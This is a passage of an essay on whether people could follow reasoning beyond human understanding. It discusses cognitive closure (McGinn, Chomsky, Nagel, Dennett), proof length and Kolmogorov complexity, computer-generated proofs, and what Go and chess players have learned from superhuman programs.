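Chunks can also contain other chunks. If each idea combines four simpler ones, an idea ten levels up contains 4¹⁰, or a little over a million, of the simplest pieces. A mathematician who uses the word "continuous" doesn't have to think through the whole definition each time. This lets people follow arguments with far more parts than they could hold in mind separately.

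This only works if the argument divides into groups that make sense on their own. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which several factors jointly affected an outcome, so that considering each factor separately gave the wrong answer. People did worse with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. They had the graphs in front of them, so forgetting the data wasn't the main difficulty.

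A statistician could still *calculate* a five-factor result with pencil and paper, but that would be the clerk's way of doing it. To follow the result, a person would need a new concept that merges two of the factors into one. Perhaps someone can always find such a concept. If there are arguments in which twenty things all depend on one another and no grouping helps, people may never be able to follow them, while a machine with a larger working memory could. (Logicians have also proved that some theorems have no short proof, which is a different obstacle.)

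### McGinn, Chomsky and Nagel on permanent limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for a limit that comes from the structure of a mind. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that theory. For example, a monkey may be able to understand some things that a rat can't, but not everything that a human can.

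To show how closure might work, McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that tables are solid and wonder why. But it could never form the idea of an atom, which nobody can see, so it would never find the ordinary physical explanation. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but we can't discover that property by looking inward or by studying the brain from outside.

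In one of his arguments, McGinn says that a full theory of how brains produce experience would cover what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. To understand the theory, people would have to understand what those experiences are like. He thinks they can't, so they can't understand the theory either.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they aren't. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a "truism". The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our ability to think to be limited in the same way. His example is a rat in a maze where the correct turns depend on prime numbers. The rat never learns the maze, however long it trains, because it lacks the concept of a prime number.

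This is a good reason to think that human minds have *some* limits, but it doesn't show where they are or whether any reasoning that matters lies beyond them. Tools can overcome some biological limits, as aeroplanes let people fly without wings. Chomsky accepts that humans can sometimes use instruments to match the navigation of ants and bees, which they can't do unaided. But someone who gets the right direction from an instrument may have no idea how to find it themselves, so his concession does little to show whether people could follow any argument.

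Chomsky also replies to Deutsch that even if the search for better explanations never ends, it may still leave things out, just as English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. The logic is sound, but the example seems to support Deutsch, because an English speaker can learn Greek from a textbook written in English.

The bat example comes from Thomas Nagel. In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), he argues that there may be facts that humans could never comprehend "even if the species lasted for ever", because our minds can't form the concepts needed. What it is like to sense the world by echoes may be one of them. But imagining an experience is different from following an argument. Nagel also says that a Martian without sight could understand lightning and rainbows as physical phenomena, and that people studying a bat's nervous system face no obstacle comparable to the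 one they face in imagining its experience. By the same reasoning, a machine could have experiences that nobody can imagine and still write a proof that people can follow.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel compared humanity to people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. A reader on the website AskPhilosophers objected to a version in which nine-year-olds can't understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. The reader pointed out that nine-year-olds are clever and may lack only time and information. This is a fair criticism of the version about ordinary children, who grow up. But nobody knows how far patient teaching would get people who stayed at a mental age of nine for life.

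More recently, *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Its argument starts with the number of possible distinctions. Any set of a network's possible internal states defines one, between the states in the set and the rest. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible distinctions, a number with 309 digits. If a network had infinitely many states, there would be more distinctions than finite descriptions, so some distinctions would have no finite description.

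As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, a real network has finitely many states, so every distinction has some description, though it may be too long to be useful. Almost all of these distinctions are also arbitrary and would be useless to any model. The counting argument therefore doesn't settle whether trained models use distinctions that people can't grasp. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for internal patterns that researchers can reliably locate and manipulate but can't interpret. Finding such a pattern would show that people lack a concept now, but they might acquire it later, just as later mathematicians supplied the concept that Cardano's readers lacked.

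### Replies to the case for limits

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness in the Times Literary Supplement, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) accepts that some things may be beyond human understanding in principle. He objects that McGinn considers only the unaided brain. Without pencil and paper, Dennett says, our brains probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus. Anyone who wants to find the limit of human thought should therefore look at people with the best tools and concepts available.

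Dennett also asks for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn's monkey isn't one, because it can't understand questions about electrons either and "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". McGinn's imaginary mind that copies its perceptions would be one, but nobody has found a real example.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, make a different objection, based on the distinction between *having* a true theory and *grasping* it. The bafflement about consciousness that McGinn describes suggests at most that people couldn't grasp the true theory. Scientists might still find it, test it and use it.

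This is more encouraging for science than for anyone hoping to follow a superintelligence. Reasoning beyond human understanding might produce a correct theory that works in practice but that no human can grasp. Vlerick and Boudry allow for this and argue only that it wouldn't stop scientific progress.

Quantum mechanics is the best real test of the distinction. The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it, and nobody can picture a particle in two places at once. Yet Boudry and colleagues describe how students improve. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even simple results step by step, while experts can often sense when an answer is wrong and can estimate the right one before doing the full calculation. A planted error and a new problem test for these same abilities, so physicists seem to follow quantum mechanics quite well without being able to picture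 it.

Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that a species adapted to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, since people now understand it with brains that have hardly changed. The story is a useful warning against declaring limits too early, but it is based only on successes, and if there are ideas people can't think, nobody could have listed them as failures.

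If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be like a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall. The learners whose scores gain a few points each time the teaching doubles would fit this pattern. Deutsch could say that such learners would eventually follow the reasoning, but if the effort grows steeply enough, they could not do so within an ordinary lifespan.

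### Are people to a superintelligence as chimpanzees are to people?

Writers who expect reasoning beyond human understanding often compare people with chimpanzees. Rees argues that since chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, there may be something that we can't understand either. Vinge makes a similar argument using a sped-up dog.

The main reply is that chimpanzees lack writing and the kind of language that people use to overcome their limits. With these tools, a person can name something that nobody understands yet, ask about it, and write down half an answer for someone else to finish. Many physicists developed quantum theory over several decades, and none of them had to hold all of it in mind from the start. The chimpanzees' failure is therefore little evidence of whether a mind with these tools could follow the reasoning of a faster or larger one.

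This seems to me to dismiss every limit too quickly, because Dennett's remark about the monkey can also be used against it. Monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't form the question. If people lacked some concept that completely, they wouldn't be baffled either, so not feeling a limit wouldn't show that there is none. *Too hard for our kind of mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, mentions the possibility that we are "smart in the wrong way", in which case longer lives and bigger notebooks might not help.

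The comparison shows that a mind can have limits it doesn't notice, but it gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to differ from people in the same way that people differ from chimpanzees.

### Teaching, tools and altered brains

If ordinary teaching isn't enough for people to follow some reasoning, they might work in groups. Boudry and colleagues point out that probably no single physicist understands everything behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the community as a whole does. Groups help when an argument divides into parts that different people can master, but adding people doesn't help if nobody can hold one of the steps in mind.

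Deutsch also counts changing our brains as a way for people to understand more, and he applies the same idea to apes. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. But if rebuilding a brain is allowed, then chimpanzees can understand quantum theory too, which removes the difference between people and apes that Deutsch's answer to Rees depends on.

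It therefore seems reasonable to treat lessons, notes and software as help for a human reader, and a rebuilt brain as a new kind of reader. The commenter who imagined teaching his kindergarten self also imagines a case in between, in which he adds hardware to his brain so slowly that it comes to feel like part of his mind. He expects that this future self could come to understand anything, but he does not expect that it could come back and explain everything to him as he is now. Nagel similarly says that if he gradually turned into a bat, nothing in his present make-up would let him imagine what the later stages would be like.

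Whether the altered person is still human depends partly on how we define the word. It is more useful to ask whether that person can teach the reasoning to anyone else. If they can, unaltered people can follow it too, and the alteration only helped someone find a good explanation. If they can't, everyone else has to take the altered person's word for it without following the argument, though they may find that easier than taking a machine's word, particularly if they know the person well.

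### What each side would have to show

To prove their view, people on Deutsch's side would have to show that every correct argument has an explanation that a person could learn within a lifetime, with parts that fit into human working memory and summaries that preserve the reasons. The example of the clerk with the pencil shows none of this. Their case would get gradually stronger if teachers kept managing to explain results that had first looked incomprehensible, but no number of successes would cover every possible argument.

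Boudry and colleagues want their opponents to prove that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help. Nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can list the tools of the future. Dennett makes a fairer demand, which is for a question that a creature can understand with an answer that it can't. Advanced AI might make it possible to meet that demand.

Suppose a machine correctly answers a question that people understand, and explains its reasoning as well as it can. Examiners then give the explanation to a group of capable people and to a second machine that has never seen the problem. If the second machine can find planted errors and solve new cases, while the people still do no better than guessing after years of lessons from different teachers, that would be strong evidence of a limit on what people can understand. The examiners would also have to test short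 sections of the argument, in case people failed only because the whole argument was too long. If the second machine could only repeat the steps, it would be more likely that the first machine had found its answer by a huge calculation, with no further reason to understand.

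## Do some true results have no short explanation?

If a machine finds an answer by a huge calculation, there may be no shorter reason for anyone to learn. Mathematicians have proved that some true results are like this, at least with a given set of concepts. It is much less clear from their theorems whether this is true of the results people care about.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program ("print 0 a million times"). So do the first million digits of π, which look random but come from a formula that fits on one line. Switching to another programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in the new language can always begin with a translator for the old one.

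Most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. Programs are also binary strings, and only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 of them are shorter than n digits. Each program prints at most one string, so at least one string of every length has no shorter program. Only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs are more than ten digits shorter than n, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of length n has such a program.

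A record of a million coin tosses therefore almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. If someone asks why it shows heads on the 500th toss, nobody can give a much better answer than pointing to the record.

Producing a short program for a string proves that it has one. Proving that it has none is much harder. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that for any given set of axioms there is some length L such that the axioms can't prove, for any particular string, that its shortest program is longer than L, even though this is true of almost all long strings. Failing to find a short program is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

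### Short theorems with very long proofs

A theorem, unlike the result of a coin toss, always has a proof, but that proof may be very long even when the theorem is short. There is no formula for calculating, from a theorem's length, how long its shortest proof could be.

In any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, some theorems have shortest proofs longer than any given computable function of the theorem's length allows, however fast that function grows. If a program could compute a limit f(n) such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, a computer could test any statement by listing every string up to that length and checking whether one was a proof. If none was, the statement would not be a theorem. But it follows from work by Gödel, Church and Turing in the 1930s that no program can sort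 theorems from non-theorems for such axioms. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) reviews this work.

Even in very simple mathematics, some true statements have no short proof. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a computer can in principle determine whether any statement is true. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that some true statements of n symbols have no proof shorter than about 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ symbols, where c is a constant. If c were 0.1, an 80-symbol statement could need a proof of about 2²⁵⁶ symbols, a number with 78 digits. Rabin thought that for short statements this would happen "very often, perhaps even almost always".

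Dean and Naibo used these results to argue that settling open questions would stay hard for computers for the same reason it is hard for people. One of their examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which now has the computer-checked AI proof that Rubinstein describes. The theorems about proof length are still correct, but they describe the worst cases. The questions mathematicians ask may be much easier, a possibility Dean and Naibo took seriously.

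A superintelligence couldn't write out 2²⁵⁶ symbols either. Very long proofs can separate machines from people only if they are short enough for a machine to find but too long for a person to read.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

The length of a proof also depends on which assumptions are allowed. In 1936 Kurt Gödel compared arithmetic that refers only to numbers with stronger systems that also refer to sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on. According to his speed-up theorem, for any computable function g, infinitely many theorems have a proof of some length k in one system but no proof as short as g(k) in the system below it. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes Gödel's conclusion that the stronger logic shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

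One example is the sentence "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols". Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true.

That argument takes a few lines, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. Peano arithmetic can still prove the sentence by checking every string shorter than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it, but this takes more than a googolplex symbols.

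### Boolos's curious inference

The sentence about the googolplex is about its own proofs, which makes it seem like a trick. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the logician George Boolos gave an example that isn't about proofs at all. It has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. The number 1 has a certain property, D.
5. If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

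The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

The first three premises define a function that grows extremely fast. They make f(1, x) equal to 2x and f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ. Then f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and a tower of only five twos has 19,729 digits.

The direct proof starts from the fact that 1 has D, concludes that 2 has D, then 3, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos proved that in a standard system of first-order logic, which allows statements about all objects but not about all sets of objects, every proof has at least f(4, 4) symbols, more than any physical device could ever write.

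Most readers will see at once that every whole number has D, so f(5, 5) must have it too. That thought relies on the idea of everything that can be reached from 1 by adding 1, and the premises don't contain it. Second-order logic, which can speak of all sets, lets us define it. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof, close to the version in Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, then goes as follows:

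1. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. The things that have D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D.
3. For every y in N, f(1, y) is in N. This holds for y = 1, because f(1, 1) is 2, and each time y goes up by 1, f(1, y) goes up by 2.
4. Suppose that for some x, f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Then the same holds for x + 1. It holds for y = 1, because f(x + 1, 1) is 2. And if f(x + 1, y) is in N, then so is f(x + 1, y + 1), because it equals f(x, f(x + 1, y)).
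5. So f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. In particular f(5, 5) is in N, and therefore has D.

The whole proof takes less than a page and doesn't require calculating f(5, 5). Negative numbers did something similar for Cardano's thirteen rules, but here there is a proof that the old concepts could never have been enough.

People use the same kind of shortcut in everyday reasoning. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof of this that avoids numbers and sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. With numbers, the argument takes a line or two, and people who have never studied logic find it obvious.

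The hard part is coming up with the concept. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to automatic theorem provers that could already express statements about sets. The programs couldn't solve it unaided. Once the researchers supplied two definitions, "inductive" and the property that f(x, y) is in N, the programs found the intermediate steps themselves. A single combined definition was also enough, and with it one program needed only a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) concludes that for some problems a more expressive language "is what brings a proof within reach at all".

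So an explanation that is impossible with one set of concepts may be easy with another. A machine that invents the right concept could make a result easier for people to follow, if it also teaches them the concept. But no set of concepts makes every proof short, because the argument that rules out a formula f(n) also applies to each stronger system.

### Chess endings that nobody can explain

An endgame table lists every chess position with a given small number of pieces and the result of each with perfect play. According to the chess site Lichess, programs build the tables backwards from checkmate. They first mark the positions where one side is checkmated, then the positions where a player can force one of those, and so on. The table is certain to be right, but it contains no plans or principles.

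Some of the wins take hundreds of moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the record as 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven. With eight, the longest win that Marc Bourzutschky had found by then, among endings without pawns, took 584 moves, though some people had expected more than 1,000. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves of the 262-move win no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* asks readers to find the only move that keeps a win, and jokes that they might understand the ending after "a few decades of intense work".

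These wins may still have a short explanation. Few players have a reason to look for one, since a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A long win can also follow a rule that people can learn. Winning with two knights against a pawn can take 115 moves, but Alexey Troitsky analysed this ending by hand in the early twentieth century and found a line on the board that the pawn must not have crossed for the knights to be sure of winning. The tables later confirmed much of his work. Nobody has found a comparable rule for the 262-move win or proved that none exists.

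### The 200-terabyte proof

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they can't. Such a split is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but no further.

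There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to split the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups, far too many to try one by one. The team used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no conditions and rules out huge numbers of combinations at once. They divided the problem into a million cases and ran them on 800 processor cores for about two days. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) later confirmed the result with a checking program that had been proved correct.

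Reading a 600-kilobyte book every day for 60 years adds up to about 13 gigabytes. Reading the certificate would take about five such lifetimes, and the proof about 15,000. Heule and colleagues call proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

People can follow the last step, though. Every successful split of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 completes a triple whichever group it joins. Nobody can briefly explain why those four numbers have to go where they do.

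In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule writes that a shorter proof would have been preferable. In 2016 the team left open whether a proof that people could read exists or a gigantic list of cases is the best anyone can do. Nobody knows how to rule out a short proof of the triples theorem when all of ordinary mathematics is allowed. Boolos could prove that his inference has no short first-order proof because first-order logic and five premises give a prover so little to work with.

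Kolmogorov complexity doesn't help here, because the triples proof has low complexity despite its enormous size. A modest program printed it, and the part of the program that states the problem is 19 lines of code. Endgame tables also come from short programs. In 1988 Charles Bennett introduced a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce a string. A record of coin tosses has high complexity but little depth, since a program can just copy it out. The triples proof and the chess tables seem to have low complexity and great depth, and a person can know the short program that produces them without understanding the result.

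### Yampolskiy on unexplainable AI

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that some decisions of advanced AI will have no explanation that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. His example is a program that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a loan. An explanation that lists all the facts and their weights is useless to the applicant, while one that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate.

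But an explanation can leave things out and still be true. The single sentence "The program would have approved the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher" can be completely accurate. An explanation can also show that a decision is right without describing how the machine reached it. Yampolskiy mentions a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing a forced mate in 12. That justification could be far shorter than the search that found the mate. Boolos's short proof is both accurate and understandable, which contradicts Yampolskiy's conclusion that no non-trivial explanation can be both.

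Yampolskiy also uses the counting argument. He represents each decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a whole number, and correctly points out that some whole numbers can't be compressed. But this doesn't show that the numbers representing an AI's decisions are among them. The argument applies equally to a bank clerk's decisions, and Yampolskiy accepts that the limit would cover people too, so it gives no reason to think superintelligence is special.

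Another of Yampolskiy's arguments relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from a given set of axioms. He pairs decisions with statements about numbers, and explanations with proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But we learn nothing about a loan decision by pairing it with an unprovable statement about numbers. Yampolskiy concedes that the pairing may not preserve meaning, which seems to remove the reason for making it.

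His more plausible argument does not depend on a theorem. A machine that can hold a trillion items in working memory might give explanations too complicated for people, who can hold only a few. Teaching experiments could test whether it would.

### Li on strategies without human-sized steps

In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, Li (2026) argues that some of a superintelligence's strategies might not break down into steps small enough for people to follow. Li starts from Landauer's principle, the physical law that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how much information it can process in one step. In Li's account, understanding a strategy means turning it into a chain of steps that each fit within this limit. An "algorithmically irreducible" strategy has no such chain, so people can check that it works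 but never know why.

The physical limit is far too high to explain why people fail to follow long arguments. At body temperature, Landauer's principle would allow a 20-watt brain to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. At that rate, it could process the whole triples proof, about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, in a quarter of a microsecond. The cause must be something else, such as the small size of working memory.

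The conclusion also assumes that some useful strategies are irreducible, which Li doesn't prove. The same paper says that small parts can combine into wholes of any complexity, and every computer program runs as a chain of tiny steps that Turing's clerk could carry out. Irreducibility would threaten understanding only if it meant that no chain is both short enough to learn and informative about why the strategy works. That may be true of some strategies, but the thermodynamic argument doesn't show it.

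### Is useful reasoning incompressible?

The fact that most strings are incompressible gives little reason to expect the same of most useful methods. A method that works on new cases has to rely on something those cases have in common, so it should have a shorter description than a list of all the answers. A record of coin tosses has no such pattern, so it doesn't help predict the next toss. Li similarly argues that intelligence is possible only because the world has patterns to compress.

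But a method can be compressible and still be too long for a person to follow. A program that recognises faces might use a million small cues, each of which matters slightly. The program would be much shorter than a list of all the photographs it could recognise, but nobody could keep track of how the cues combine.

A simple method can also produce answers that have no simple reasons. Anyone can understand how an endgame table works, but if someone asks why a particular king move wins, the only answer may be that every other move fails, followed by an enormous list of variations. A superintelligence might have no better explanation to offer, because it had found its answer through an ordinary search that was too long for people, not through an insight they lacked.

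Nobody knows how many useful results are like this. The number will probably grow as computing gets cheaper, because longer searches can settle questions for which nobody has found the right concept.

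## Have people learned from superhuman game-playing programs?

Go and chess players have spent longer than anyone else studying machines that outplay them. They have learned little from endgame tables, because the tables give perfect moves without reasons. They have learned more from programs that play whole games, but a player who improves may have understood why a program's moves work or may only have copied them.

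### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in Seoul. People still discuss AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game.

The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Go teachers said to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, which lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line in exchange for influence over the centre. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that shocked players wondered whether the program's human operator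 had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, watching in DeepMind's London office, remembers an hour or two of discussion about what the plan could be. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) reports that Lee took 15 minutes to reply. But the European champion Fan Hui, who had been advising DeepMind, needed only about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board.

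*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. The program could make this estimate because, as Google DeepMind explains, it had first learned how people play from thousands of expert games. The figure therefore measures how unlikely a person was to choose the move, not how hard the move is to understand. Silver says that Go players now consider the move reasonable.

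Still, people can easily find reasons for a move after it has won, and those reasons may be wrong. Players would show their understanding better if they could use the program's ideas in positions they had never seen.

Superhuman Go programs gave people plenty to study. In 2017 Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo and said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that a few months later AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat the version that had beaten Ke by 89 games to 11. Ke's verdict seems too harsh, because according to Silver, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, and only later dropped some of them in favour of its own. Similarly, *Acquisition of chess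 knowledge in AlphaZero* reports finding many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a related program that had never seen a human game.

### How professional Go changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the effect on professional Go players in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves played from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after the move it rated best and after the professional's move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own move and 52% after the professional's, the professional's move scores 97.

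Average move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. After adjusting for who was playing and how far the game had gone, Shin and colleagues estimated the rise at about 0.6 points for most moves. The rise was about 1.1 points for novel moves, meaning the move in each game that first made it differ from every earlier game on record. Novel moves went from being 0.6 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo to 0.1 points worse afterwards.

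Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move would add up to 18 points against an opponent who still played to the old standard. By KataGo's estimate, that is enough to turn an even game into one with a 68% chance of winning. *Computers and chess masters* cites Choi and colleagues, who found that quality rose by two points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

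Shin and colleagues also tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% improved too. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game by move 21. It even rose on moves played right after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

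These results make it unlikely that players improved only by rote learning, but they don't show that players know why their new moves are good. Go programs usually display several good moves, and a player who copied the second one would count as differing from the program. Players can also pick up a habit, such as invading the corner early, and apply it in new positions without being able to explain why it works.

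There is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a comparison with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software. They did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. (Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, which would exaggerate the difference.)

The change in style was smaller than some players expected. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds a burst of change in openings around 2018 but calls it "brief and historically modest". Openings had changed more in the mid-twentieth century, without help from computers.

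*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the opening. It measures "tension", which is high when the fates of many groups of stones depend on one another. The researchers repeatedly placed an extra stone at random on the board and recorded which parts of KataGo's territory forecast shifted together. Tension in professional games is higher now than in 1980 and is close to the level in games between strong programs. Programs can't be the whole reason, despite the paper's title, because the rise began around 2008, when the best programs were still weaker than professionals.

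Cerioli and colleagues also found that people make more errors as unsettled fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have apparently learned to reach the kind of position that programs play well, but not to play it as well as programs do. Limited working memory might explain both this and why people struggled with graphs in which four or five factors interact, but nobody has tested that explanation in Go.

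Players may also understand more of a program's strategy than their moves show. In 2022 Meta released Diplodocus, a program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. When it played Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, it built a navy and left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that this worked because most French players didn't see a German fleet as a threat and so didn't attack. Zijlstra suspects that copying the opening would improve his average results, but he hates the thought of throwing away a good game, so he plays a milder version instead. Poker professionals were more willing to copy a program. After Libratus beat several of them in 2017 with bets many times the size of the pot, such bets became much more common in high-stakes games.

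### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues made the most direct attempt to teach people a machine's ideas. They searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't have, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers at each layer, and uses these lists to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. A separate search looks ahead along many lines of play. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in one layer, meaning a set of weights, one for each number in that layer's list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

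To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. At every step, the chosen line had to score at least as high as the rejected ones. If the point of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the rule. From the sets of weights that met these conditions, they picked the one with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero.

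Suppose a layer held three numbers instead of 16,384, and the chosen line led to 2, 5, 1 while the rejected line led to 2, 3, 4. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on the others gives the chosen line the higher score, 5 against 3. But a weight of −1 on the third number and 0 on the others would also work, giving −1 against −4. The researchers therefore compared each chosen line with several rejected ones, at several depths, to narrow down the possible weights. They then looked for other positions in which the same weights gave AlphaZero's choice the higher score, and used these as examples of the concept.

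Many of the directions they found were useless or already familiar to chess players, so they applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. To pass, a concept had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
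- **Novelty.** They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and extracted the basic patterns in each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns could always reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of human patterns. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. Many of the rest were already known or applied to only one position, so they were not necessarily too hard to learn. But the researchers selected for concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network, so their results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

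The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

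| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three players apparently had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, so together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle in the second test than in the first. If the teaching had done nothing and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, there would still have been a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved.

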